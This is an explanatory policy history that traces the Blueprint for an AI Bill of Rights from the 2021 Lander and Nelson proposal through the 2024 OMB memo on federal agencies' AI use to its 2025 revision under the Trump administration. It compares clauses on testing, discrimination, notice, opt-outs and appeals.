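# What became of the AI Bill of Rights: from Eric Lander's White House office to later policy

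## What Lander proposed and what the Blueprint said

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper, on 4 October 2022. OSTP advises the US president on science and technology but does not regulate. The paper sets out five protections people should have when software helps decide whether they get a job, a loan, medical treatment or a government benefit. It grew out of an October 2021 magazine article in which Eric Lander, the biologist who then headed OSTP, and his deputy Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, called for a "bill of rights" for a world of artificial intelligence. The Blueprint was not binding, but some of its contents reappeared in 2024 in rules that bound federal agencies. The Trump administration replaced those rules in 2025.

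### The article of October 2021

*Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021), published in Wired on 8 October, began with documented harms: facial recognition that led to wrongful arrests, hiring tools that rejected well-qualified women, and a health algorithm that understated kidney disease in Black patients, which kept some of them from getting transplants. Lander and Nelson attributed many of these failures to poor training data (the examples from which a system learns) and to developers who had not audited their products properly. Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights soon after ratifying the Constitution, to guard against the powerful government they had just created. Lander and Nelson argued that the country now needed a similar guard against its own technologies.

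They offered four rights, as "possibilities" for discussion:

- to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects one's civil rights or civil liberties
- freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and representative training data
- freedom from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, in the community and at work
- meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm

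They called listing the rights "just a first step" and suggested ways to protect them. The federal government could refuse to buy products that fail to respect the rights, or require its contractors to use technology that complies. New laws and regulations could fill the gaps, and states could adopt similar practices. Purchasing conditions are attractive because the government is a very large customer and a president can change many of its buying rules without Congress.

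Lander repeated the point at a Stanford University conference that autumn. According to TechTarget's *Biden's top science advisor working on AI bill of rights* (2021), he wanted an enforceable bill of rights and suggested federal and state procurement, new laws or litigation as ways to enforce it. He also wanted a person who could explain each decision and answer for it.

### Who wrote which part

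Lander resigned on 7 February 2022, after Politico reported on a White House investigation into his conduct, according to Scientific American's *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander*. Nine days later, President Biden asked Nelson to perform the director's duties. The White House (2022) listed "a people's Bill of Rights for automated technologies" among OSTP's priorities under her leadership. The Senate did not confirm a permanent director, Arati Prabhakar, until September, at most a few weeks before the Blueprint appeared.

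The Blueprint has no byline, but the evidence suggests that Nelson's team wrote it. Nextgov's *White House OSTP Deputy Director to Step Down* (2023) credits the team. Data & Society's *Celebrating the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* names two coauthors, the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who both worked at OSTP during the drafting. In Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Venkatasubramanian said a whole team worked on it and recalled the Wired article as an op-ed that Nelson had published.

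Lander and Nelson jointly issued the public call of 2021, which proposed four rights and listed methods of enforcing them. Lander also ran the office for the first four months of the year-long process that produced the Blueprint. Nelson, Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and their colleagues developed the five principles and the detailed practices behind them.

The Blueprint's ideas began outside OSTP. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces them through a decade of work by civil rights groups, academics, companies and earlier administrations, starting with a set of civil rights principles for "big data" in 2014. It also roughly matches the Blueprint's five principles to the five most common themes in 84 AI ethics documents that other researchers compared in 2019. This makes the Blueprint's influence harder to establish, because a later rule that requires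 transparency or bias testing may draw on the Blueprint or on the same earlier work.

### Five principles and a broad scope

OSTP addressed each principle to the reader as "you" and backed it with real cases, mostly without naming the companies involved.

1. Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before use, monitor it afterwards and be prepared to withdraw it. Hundreds of hospitals had installed a model to predict sepsis; an independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed and tired staff with false alerts.
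2. Algorithmic discrimination protections. People should not suffer unjustified different treatment or impacts because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. More than 500 universities used a model to predict which students would drop out. It took race as a direct input, and Black students were up to four times as likely as otherwise similar white students to get a high-risk label.
3. Data privacy. Systems should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in its use. Breathing machines for sleep apnoea sent usage data to patients' insurers, who could then refuse to cover the device. The patients did not know.
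4. Notice and explanation. People should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to the result. One lawyer, whose client had lost home care funded by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), learned only from a witness in court that the state had adopted a new eligibility algorithm.
5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and to reach a person who can fix a problem. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. Doctors were afraid to override it, and she went without pain relief.

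Despite its title, the Blueprint also covers systems that do not use AI. It applies to any automated system that has the potential to meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. Nearly any use of computation to determine outcomes, aid decisions or collect data counts as an automated system, except passive infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. Rights include voting, free speech and privacy; opportunities include education, housing, credit and employment; critical services include healthcare and government benefits. A formula with three variables would fall within the Blueprint if a landlord used it to screen tenants, while a large neural network that sharpens holiday photos probably would not. OSTP chose this test because technical definitions of AI date quickly and simpler tools can do the same damage.

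The definition of algorithmic discrimination is also broad. It includes unjustified "impacts" as well as different treatment, so it covers cases in which nobody intended to discriminate, which US lawyers call disparate impact. OSTP wrote that such discrimination "may" violate the law, depending on the circumstances, so the definition goes beyond existing legal duties.

### The technical companion

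The principles take up three pages. A technical companion, *From Principles to Practice*, takes up about forty more, and in it OSTP tried to turn the principles into instructions. For each principle, the companion describes the problem, lists what to expect of automated systems, and gives examples of laws or practices that already do something similar.

The Blueprint's specific guidance is in its expectations. To prevent discrimination, it expects developers to start at the design stage by reviewing the input data and its history, as well as accessibility for people with disabilities. They should then look for proxies, attributes that stand in for a protected trait (a postcode can stand in for race), by testing whether each attribute correlates with demographic data. Next, they should test for disparities between groups, both before release and in use. If they find a disparity, they should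 compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact, or change the inputs. If that does not help enough, the organisation should reconsider using the system at all. The organisation should also write up the results in an algorithmic impact assessment and publish it whenever possible.

Both before launch and for as long as a system is used, OSTP also wanted developers to compare it with the procedure it replaces and to treat existing human performance as the minimum standard. In high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, it wanted them to use only models whose behaviour someone can fully explain in advance. Read strictly, that would rule out most large neural networks for sentencing and bail decisions.

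### What survived from the four rights

All four rights of 2021 have a recognisable successor in the Blueprint, though none came through unchanged.

Lander and Nelson proposed a right to know about AI, limited to decisions that affect civil rights and civil liberties. OSTP made this the principle of notice and explanation, extended it to any outcome of a system within the Blueprint's scope, and added that the notice should identify who is responsible for the system.

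The Blueprint divided the 2021 proposal's freedom from unaudited AI between two principles. Accuracy came under the principle on safe and effective systems, while bias and representative data came under the one on discrimination. In both, the audit became "independent evaluation", with results made public "whenever possible". This is more detailed than the 2021 version but weaker, because it turns a person's freedom from unaudited systems into a recommendation to the organisations that run them.

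The Blueprint moved surveillance, a separate right in the article, into its data privacy principle. Under that principle, people should be free from "unchecked" surveillance, with a firmer line against continuous monitoring in education, work and housing where it is likely to limit their rights or opportunities. Much of the rest of the principle, on consent and limits to data collection, has no counterpart among the article's four rights.

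Recourse changed the most between Lander's 2021 proposal and the Blueprint. In 2021 it was a right to do something about harm, which a reader could have taken to include going to court. In the Blueprint it means timely access to a person who can reconsider the decision and correct it. The Blueprint also added a right to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human.

### Legal status

The Blueprint kept more of the proposed rights than of the proposed methods for enforcing them. In a disclaimer on the second page, OSTP stated that the document is non-binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". It creates no right enforceable in court and does not limit any agency's lawful activities, including police and intelligence work. OSTP also acknowledged that giving people notice might be inappropriate in law enforcement and that some of the protections would require new laws or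 policies. It took no position on any bill then under discussion.

The White House made something like a promise only on purchasing. In a fact sheet issued the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), it said it would develop new policies for using and buying AI across federal agencies. The fact sheet also lists agency actions that "advance the Blueprint", including forthcoming guidance on tenant screening and a proposed rule on discrimination by clinical algorithms. Some of these actions predated the Blueprint, such as the May 2022 guidance on hiring algorithms and disability.

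Commentary for employers and from digital rights advocates both noted the gap between Lander's proposal and the Blueprint. The HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), written for employers, called the "blueprint" framing a step back from the original call. Common Dreams' *Biden Takes 'Important First Step' With AI Bill of Rights Blueprint* (2022) reported that many digital rights advocates welcomed the document, while others found it "toothless".

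US policy instruments vary widely in legal force. A white paper binds nobody, and a voluntary standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST framework), applies only to organisations that choose it. An executive order, such as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, directs federal agencies until a president revokes it. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), such as its 2024 memo on agencies' use of AI, sets detailed rules that agencies must follow. A statute needs a vote of Congress or a state legislature, but it can bind private companies and does not lapse when a new president takes office.

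### The Chamber of Commerce objects

The US Chamber of Commerce, the lobby group for the country's biggest companies, attacked the Blueprint on the day it came out, warning that it "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage". In a letter to Prabhakar dated 11 October, the Chamber objected that the process had lacked openness and that OSTP's only formal request for information had concerned biometrics (technologies that identify people or infer things about them from faces, voices or movements) rather than AI in general (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022). It said the definition of "automated system" was so broad that it created uncertainty and could make it harder to agree on terminology with allies. It called giving journalists and outside auditors unfiltered access to systems "pointless" while no standards for auditing AI existed. It also argued that data privacy was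 a separate subject and did not belong in the document.

OSTP had described its consultation differently. In *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the post that launched the document, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) wrote that they had heard from hundreds of people over a year, nearly all of them eager for clear federal guidelines. The Blueprint's appendix lists six public panels, 130 responses to the request for information, two listening sessions with more than 300 participants, and meetings with companies and civil society groups. The list of meetings includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chamber itself, which had also answered the request for information.

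The Chamber was right, though, that the request concerned biometrics, as did the two listening sessions OSTP held to follow up on it. OSTP consulted widely about the problem, but the appendix mentions no public comment period on a draft of the five principles.

The Chamber also had a point about auditing, since there were no agreed standards. But OSTP had presented its expectations as a starting point for developing them, and had made evaluators' access subject to privacy, security and intellectual property law. The objection to the definition is weaker because it leaves out the second half of the scope test. OSTP regarded privacy as necessary for achieving the other four principles, and several of its own cases, such as the breathing machines, would be hard to place under a single subject.

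Businesses were divided over the Blueprint. BSA (2022), a trade group for software companies, applauded the administration's work on the day of publication. The Chamber remained opposed. Bloomberg Law's *US Business Lobby Targets White House AI Ethics Proposal* (2023) reported that in February 2023 it filed public-records requests to find out who had helped to write the Blueprint and which businesses they had spoken to. By that summer others were urging the White House to make the Blueprint mandatory. The Chamber responded in August with more requests, to OSTP and to the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying. In *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023), Chamber vice president Tom Quaadman quoted OSTP's own disclaimer that the Blueprint was a white paper and not government policy.

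## How the Blueprint entered federal rules, 2022 to 2024

On 26 January 2023, less than four months after the Blueprint came out, NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, released its voluntary framework. The framework covers much of the same ground as the Blueprint but is unlikely to have resulted from it, because work on the framework started first. Congress ordered it in the National AI Initiative Act, part of the defence act for fiscal 2021, according to FedScoop's *White House science policy chief*. According to MeriTalk, NIST had been working on it since July 2021, three months before Lander and Nelson published their article. The Blueprint listed the unfinished framework among its examples of how to put the first principle into practice.

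OSTP could still have shaped the content. Nelson said at the framework's launch that her office had given "extensive input and insight" during the drafting. She also said NIST had been "at the table" while OSTP developed the Blueprint, so ideas may have moved in both directions. She did not say in either remark that any particular passage had changed as a result.

NIST also published a draft table for comment, the *Crosswalk*. It lists the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI next to similar terms from the Blueprint and three other texts: the 2019 AI recommendation of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries); the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal; and Executive Order 13960, President Trump's December 2020 order on federal use of AI. For example, "explainable and interpretable" in the framework is matched with the Blueprint's "notice and explanation". But the OECD recommendation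 and the Trump order, both older than the Blueprint, also have entries for all seven characteristics, so the overlap is poor evidence that NIST took anything from OSTP. The table also has no entry for the Blueprint's fifth principle, on human alternatives and fallback.

The main difference between the documents is who decides which risks matter. Friedler and Selbst single out the NIST framework's statement that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Each organisation identifies the risks it cares about and how much of each to accept, so one with a high tolerance can implement the framework while doing little or nothing. In the Blueprint, OSTP named the harms in advance. Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects more Black applicants than white applicants with similar records. A landlord using the NIST framework could record the disparity, judge it tolerable and keep using the software,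 as far as housing law allowed. A landlord following the Blueprint should look for a less discriminatory model and, failing that, reconsider using the software.

### The dispute in Congress

Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairmen of the House science and oversight committees, wrote to OSTP's director, Prabhakar, a week before NIST released the final framework. In the letter, which ExecutiveGov dates to 19 January 2023, they alleged that the Blueprint and the framework conflicted over how to define AI and what makes a system trustworthy. They also asked OSTP 17 questions. One was whether it had coordinated with NIST, according to Akin Gump's *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023).

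They also preferred NIST's process. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* quotes their praise for its workshops and multiple public drafts, which they said OSTP had failed to match. A committee spokesperson told the outlet that definitions were the main concern. NIST defines an AI system as one that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people set, while OSTP's "automated system" covers nearly any computation that informs a decision. Nicole Foster, who worked on AI policy at Amazon Web Services, agreed that the documents were inconsistent. She doubted this mattered much while both were voluntary, but said definitions would matter a great deal in binding rules.

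Some months later, Prabhakar replied that "these documents are not contradictory," in a letter FedScoop obtained and reported on in *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. She argued that the Blueprint could not clash with NIST's definition of AI because OSTP had not adopted a definition and had addressed the broader set of automated systems. She added that both documents protect intellectual property when outsiders evaluate a system. Lucas still maintained that any discrepancy could confuse industry.

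Prabhakar was right that an organisation could follow both documents. One that met the Blueprint's expectations would have little trouble with a framework that lets users set their own tolerance for risk. Her answer on definitions was less reassuring, since a company would still have to work out which of its systems each document covered. The reported exchange also does not address risk tolerance, where the documents differ most.

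### The first year in the departments

Federal departments could have adopted the Blueprint on their own. In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) examined whether they had. Starting in October 2023, the three researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University searched the public records of 15 departments for mentions of the Blueprint by name and for work that matched any of its principles.

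Five departments had named the Blueprint: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve had done work that matched it since October 2022, but Lage and colleagues could trace little of that work to the Blueprint. Some of it continued older projects. The Defense Department had announced plans for AI principles in 2018, and the Department of Health and Human Services had issued a playbook on trustworthy AI in September 2021. Departments gave different reasons for other work. Treasury, for example, appointed a "Responsible AI Official" in December 2022 as part of its plan to comply with Executive Order 13960. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint appeared, and the researchers thought that public concern about AI and the duty to obey executive orders had probably influenced the departments more than the Blueprint had.

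Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's impact on the departments seemed "limited to non-existent". Their method cannot quite support "non-existent", because officials who borrow from a non-binding paper have no reason to cite it, and a search of public records will miss such borrowing. They acknowledge this, and say that a proper test would need extensive interviews and a closer look at sub-units and independent agencies. Their counts are also slightly inconsistent. Twelve out of 15 leaves three exceptions, but they name only two (Interior and Transportation), and they credit Health and Human Services with "adherence to the Blueprint" without including it in the five.

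### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 memo

The Blueprint's route into binding rules ran through the White House. Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14110*, gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. Section 10.1(b)(iv) told OMB to require minimum practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the NIST framework:

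- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of data
- assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring systems continuously
- offering human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions

Biden did not specify which practice came from which document.

OMB published a draft memo two days after the order, from which Friedler and Selbst infer that drafting had begun before the order was issued. Congress had also required this kind of guidance twice, first in 2020 with the AI in Government Act and again in 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. The order may therefore have confirmed a choice of sources that OMB's staff had already made.

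OMB then invited public comments on the draft, a step Lucas and Comer had faulted OSTP for skipping. OMB counted 208 written submissions in its reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). One commenter doubted that OMB had the authority to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. In response, OMB cited the two acts and its older power to set binding policy on government information technology. Others wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but it declined to promise this in advance.

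Shalanda Young, OMB's director, issued the final memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 March 2024. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply the minimum practices to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, "or else stop using the AI until they achieve compliance" (Young, 2024).

The minimum practices did not apply to intelligence agencies, and the memo did not cover AI in national security systems. An agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. Its chief AI officer, whom every agency had to appoint, could waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Commenters had complained that this gave the officers too much discretion, so OMB required the officers to recertify waivers every year and publish a summary of each, as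 far as the law allowed.

The memo governed only agencies' own use of AI and created no rights for the public, so nobody could sue under it. Parts of the Blueprint's text became compulsory for agencies, but Young named the Blueprint itself only as an optional source of further good practice, alongside the NIST framework and international standards.

### The testing clause in both versions

The clause on testing shows how OMB turned the Blueprint's wording into a rule.

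| Point | White House OSTP, Blueprint (2022) | Young, 2024 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Systems "should undergo extensive testing before deployment" | Agencies "must conduct adequate testing" |
| Aim | The technology "will work in its real-world context" | The AI "will work in its intended real-world context" |
| Guidance | "domain-specific best practices, when available" | "domain-specific best practices, when available" |
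| What to consider | "both the specific technology used and the roles of any human operators" or reviewers | "both the specific technology used and feedback from human operators", reviewers, employees and customers |
| Conditions | "should mirror as closely as possible" those of deployment | "should mirror as closely as possible" those of deployment |
| Standard to meet | At least existing human performance | Expected benefits achieved and risks sufficiently mitigated |
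| Bad result | Consider not deploying the system | "the agency should not use the AI" |
| No access to the model | Not covered in this clause | Query the system and study its outputs, or have the vendor run the agency's test data |

OMB changed "should" to "must" for the duty to test, but kept "should" for most of the details. It also dropped human performance as the minimum standard. The closest remaining provision is in the memo's rules on impact assessments, under which an agency that cannot measure the benefits of its AI should show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives.

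The last row adds to the Blueprint's clause. For example, a veterans' hospital that wanted to buy a sepsis model like the one that had disappointed other hospitals would have to test it in conditions close to those on its own wards. If the vendor kept the code secret, the hospital could feed the model patient records and check the predictions.

### Scope, discrimination and appeals

OMB also adopted the Blueprint's three groups of protected interests (rights, opportunities and access to services) and much of the wording within each group. Its main additions were human autonomy, insurance and transport, and it left out the Blueprint's "non-deceptive information about goods and services".

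The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people, but the memo's category of rights-impacting AI is narrower. It includes only AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal or similarly significant effect on a specific person or entity. Some commenters had asked OMB to add automated decision-making systems to its definition of AI. OMB refused because such systems do not always use AI, and kept the definition in the 2020 act. If a federal housing agency screened tenants with a three-variable formula that an official had written by hand, the memo would not apply. It would apply if software had learned the formula from past cases, because Young specified that no system is too simple to count as AI.

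To make the categories easier to apply, OMB listed uses it presumed to affect rights, including tenant screening, decisions on government benefits, and hiring. A chief AI officer could override the presumption for a particular system, but only after a documented risk assessment.

Agencies had to test whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. Checking for proxies was recommended but not required. If agencies could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the system for decisions. The Blueprint was broader because it covered unjustified impacts whether or not they broke the law.

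Young's appeal clause also closely matches the Blueprint's. The Blueprint said people should have "timely human consideration and remedy by a fallback and escalation process" when a system failed, made an error or had effects they wished to contest. Young required "timely human consideration and potential remedy, if appropriate" through "a fallback and escalation system" for people who wished to contest negative effects. She required this only "where practicable", but agencies that could not offer an appeal had to arrange some other form of human oversight.

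The right to opt out also became a duty on agencies to offer a human alternative "where practicable". The duty did not apply to AI used solely to detect fraud, deal with cybersecurity incidents or conduct criminal investigations, and a chief AI officer could waive it if the human alternative would be less fair or would burden the agency too much. Agencies also had to notify people of adverse decisions that AI led to, such as a refusal of benefits, but they did not have to explain those decisions unless an existing rule required it.

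### How strong the textual evidence is

Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the 2024 memo, so she has an interest in showing that her work mattered. Readers can check her account by comparing the two texts. Her involvement in both also helps to explain how the phrases could have moved from the Blueprint to the memo.

The shared wording is good evidence that OMB's drafters worked from the Blueprint, but much weaker evidence that agencies would have avoided such duties without it. The 2020 act already required guidance on preventing bias, and Executive Order 13960 had set out principles on accuracy, monitoring and transparency. OMB would probably have written some rules on testing and discrimination anyway, though it is harder to guess whether they would have included an opt-out.

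This is consistent with the university study by Lage and colleagues, which looked for voluntary uptake in 15 departments during the Blueprint's first year and found few signs of it. Friedler and Selbst examined a memo that OMB, which is not one of those departments, issued almost six months after that year ended. A wider search for the Blueprint's name would still have missed the borrowed clauses, because OMB did not credit them. The departments mostly carried on with their own plans while the Blueprint was optional, and OMB then made parts of it compulsory.

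### Privacy and purchasing

OMB left out most of the Blueprint's data privacy principle. Young excluded risks to the privacy and security of the data that goes into AI systems, leaving them to the government's general privacy policies. Friedler and Selbst suggest two reasons. They report anecdotally that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already did everything necessary, which made new privacy rules hard to justify within the government. OMB's privacy staff also work in a different office from the one that led the drafting, which may have played a part.

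Protections against surveillance, which OSTP had placed under privacy, fared better. OMB presumed that workplace surveillance, online monitoring of students and police tracking of people's locations affect rights, so agencies that used AI for these purposes had to follow the minimum practices.

Executive Order 14110 also directed OMB to bring federal contracts into line with the new rules, which was close to what Lander and Nelson had suggested in 2021. OMB did so in September 2024 with memorandum M-24-18, which required agencies to ensure that the AI they bought met the earlier 2024 memo's requirements if its use affected rights or safety.

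## What the Trump administration removed and what it kept

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, seven weeks after the deadline for agencies to apply the 2024 memo's minimum practices. That day he revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That order revoked 78 Biden orders and memoranda, according to a later order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

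The list also included Executive Order 14091, Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity. Young had taken the 2024 memo's definitions of "equity" and "algorithmic discrimination" from that order. The memo stayed in force for another ten weeks, even though the order defining two of its key terms had been revoked.

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He gave OMB 60 days to revise the 2024 memo and the accompanying purchasing memo, M-24-18. He also told senior officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and identify anything that might hinder American "global AI dominance". Agencies that could not withdraw such a measure immediately had to provide every exemption it allowed until they could.

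OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed the memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) on 3 April, ten days after OMB's deadline. OMB issued a new purchasing memo, M-25-22, with it. Both became public on 7 April, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government* (2025).

### The administration's reasons

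Trump did not mention AI in his stated reasons for the revocations of 20 January. He accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and singled out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, border policy and "climate extremism".

The order of 23 January did give a reason specific to AI, that systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), called Executive Order 14110 "dangerous" and objected to "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". That objection fits the parts of Biden's order that dealt with private developers, some of whom had to share safety test results with the government. It fits the 2024 memo less well, because the memo bound only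 federal agencies.

By April the administration's argument was mostly about bureaucracy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said the new memos would replace a "risk-averse" approach with a "forward-leaning" one, and recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Both documents also promised strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The fact sheet described useful federal AI, such as a tool that helps Veterans Affairs clinicians find lung nodules, but gave no example of a project that the old rules had delayed.

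### What happened to the Blueprint itself

The Blueprint came off the White House website on inauguration day. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025), posted the next day, accurately reported that the White House had removed it "immediately", but that wording makes the removal sound more targeted than it probably was. A new president normally remakes the whole site, as NBC News' *Government webpages vanish under Trump, from DEI to reproductive rights* noted, so Biden-era documents would have gone whatever they contained. The National Archives keeps a frozen copy of the old site online, according to a guide from Bucknell University, and Friedler and Selbst cite the Blueprint's launch post from that archive.

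Some advocates had expected the administration to remove more. A week before the inauguration, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), a civil liberties group, posted its own copies of more than 250 federal documents and web pages on AI and related subjects.

Removals from agencies' own websites look more deliberate, because agencies do not start a new website with each president, so someone has to choose which documents to remove. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, took down its May 2023 guidance on AI after Andrea Lucas became acting chair. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) links this to Trump's January orders and adds that the underlying laws still apply to employers.

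Neither of Trump's January orders names the Blueprint or formally withdraws it. The review of actions taken under Executive Order 14110 could not have covered it either, because it was published a year before that order. OSTP had said from the start that the Blueprint was not government policy, so there was little to withdraw. Revoking Executive Order 14110 had more practical effect, because in that order Biden had told OMB to derive its rules from the Blueprint.

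The Trump administration came closest to withdrawing the Blueprint in OMB's 2025 memo, which no longer recommended it to agencies as further reading. OMB also cut the NIST framework and international standards from the same passage.

### The two memos compared

By Friedler and Selbst's count, the 2025 memo has roughly 9,700 words, about a third fewer than its predecessor's 14,700. It keeps the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventory of AI use cases and the rule that agencies must stop using AI that does not comply.

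| Provision | Young, 2024 memo | OMB, 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, with extra duties for rights-impacting AI | High-impact AI, with one set of duties |
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Must "reflect expected real-world outcomes" |
| Impact assessment | Required; agencies should not use AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Required; adds a cost analysis and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
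| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year | Periodic human review, "where feasible" |
| Human oversight and staff training | Required | Required |
| Disparities between groups | Test for them, mitigate them, and stop if the risk of unlawful discrimination remains | No separate duty; the assessment covers planned mitigation of harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Notice | That AI is in use, and when it leads to an adverse decision | No direct notice, except in some pilots |
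| Opt-out | "Where practicable" | Only in pilots, "when possible" |
| Appeal to a person | "Where practicable" | "When appropriate" |
| Public involvement | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Failure to comply | Stop using the AI | Stop using the AI |

The loss of notice weakens the right of appeal that OMB kept. Suppose an agency's software flags a veteran's claim as fraudulent. Under the 2024 memo, the agency would normally have had to tell the veteran that AI had led to the decision and how to get in touch. Under the 2025 memo, the veteran should still have access to human review, but the agency need not mention the AI, so the veteran may not know there is a faulty model to complain about. The lawyer in the Blueprint's Medicaid case had the same problem. A coalition led by the ACLU (2025) had asked OMB in March to keep both kinds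 of notice, arguing that they built on the law and on the first Trump administration's policies.

Friedler and Selbst read the removal of notice and the opt-out as a move away from individual rights and towards risk regulation, in which an organisation manages hazards but has few obligations to any particular person. They compare the new single category with the EU's AI Act, which also groups safety and fundamental rights under "high risk".

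Little of the Blueprint's own phrasing survived. OMB dropped the phrases about "domain-specific best practices" and test conditions that "mirror" deployment, and cut the "fallback and escalation system" from the appeal clause. It kept, almost word for word, its own 2024 addition on testing systems whose code the agency cannot see. The definition of high-impact AI is closer to the original. It still covers civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, then access to education, housing, credit and employment, then critical government services, although "equitable access" is now "access".

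OMB also made it easier for an AI use to avoid the minimum practices. Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are now exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Young had encouraged pilots but had not exempted those that ran in real-world conditions. An official other than the chief AI officer can now set aside the presumption that listed uses are covered, and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The list no longer includes election infrastructure, tenant screening, or student monitoring and other uses in education, but it still includes hiring, policing and government benefits. A use missing from the list can still count as high-impact if it meets the definition.

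The 2025 memo is stricter in one respect, because it does not provide for the year-long extensions that OMB could grant under the 2024 memo. But it gave every agency another year to comply, until 3 April 2026.

### Discrimination and disparate impact

In its 2025 memo, OMB dropped the words "equity" and "bias" and the duties to mitigate "harmful bias" and disparities that decreased equity. It asked instead for "appropriate mitigations" and referred to unlawful discrimination and violations of civil rights law.

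Some of this could be plain editing. Friedler and Selbst point out that merging the two categories made certain passages redundant, and that a shorter memo seems to have been a goal. But they think OMB probably meant to weaken the protections, and a small change in the list of AI risks supports their view. The 2024 list included outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect", which the 2025 list changed to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The new wording drops the reference to effects and is slightly longer, so OMB can't have made this change to shorten the memo.

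Later in April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs the government away from disparate impact, the theory that discrimination can be unintentional. Friedler and Selbst report that he said the doctrine "violates our Constitution", a claim they call plainly wrong as a description of current law.

The order matters for AI because algorithms seldom discriminate in the way that other theories of discrimination require. A benefits model might reject more Black applicants than white applicants in similar circumstances because it gives weight to postcodes, even though nobody intended the result and race is not among the inputs. The 2024 memo required the agency to look for such a gap and address it if it amounted to harmful bias, even if it was legal. Under the 2025 memo, the agency can consider only whether the gap is unlawful, and an agency that follows the president's view of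 the law will usually find that it isn't.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court, so people may still be able to bring disparate impact claims under laws that allow them. The memo creates no rights for the public, so people cannot bring such claims under it. Agencies and OMB, which answer to the president, decide what the memo's civil rights wording requires.

### Why so much stayed

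The new administration was hostile to Biden's AI policy but kept a surprising amount of it, partly because of existing law. The 2020 and 2022 acts behind the 2024 memo still required guidance that dealt with bias, and the 2022 act also required the use case inventories. OMB could rewrite the memo, but it could not withdraw it without replacing it.

The 2022 act also told OMB to draw on Trump's Executive Order 13960, which Biden never revoked. The explanatory text for one of the order's nine principles covers civil rights, but none of the principles mentions equity. OMB made a similar distinction between civil rights and equity in 2025. The administration could also present these rules as its own, as the White House did in a January 2025 fact sheet claiming credit for the first guidance on federal agencies' adoption of AI.

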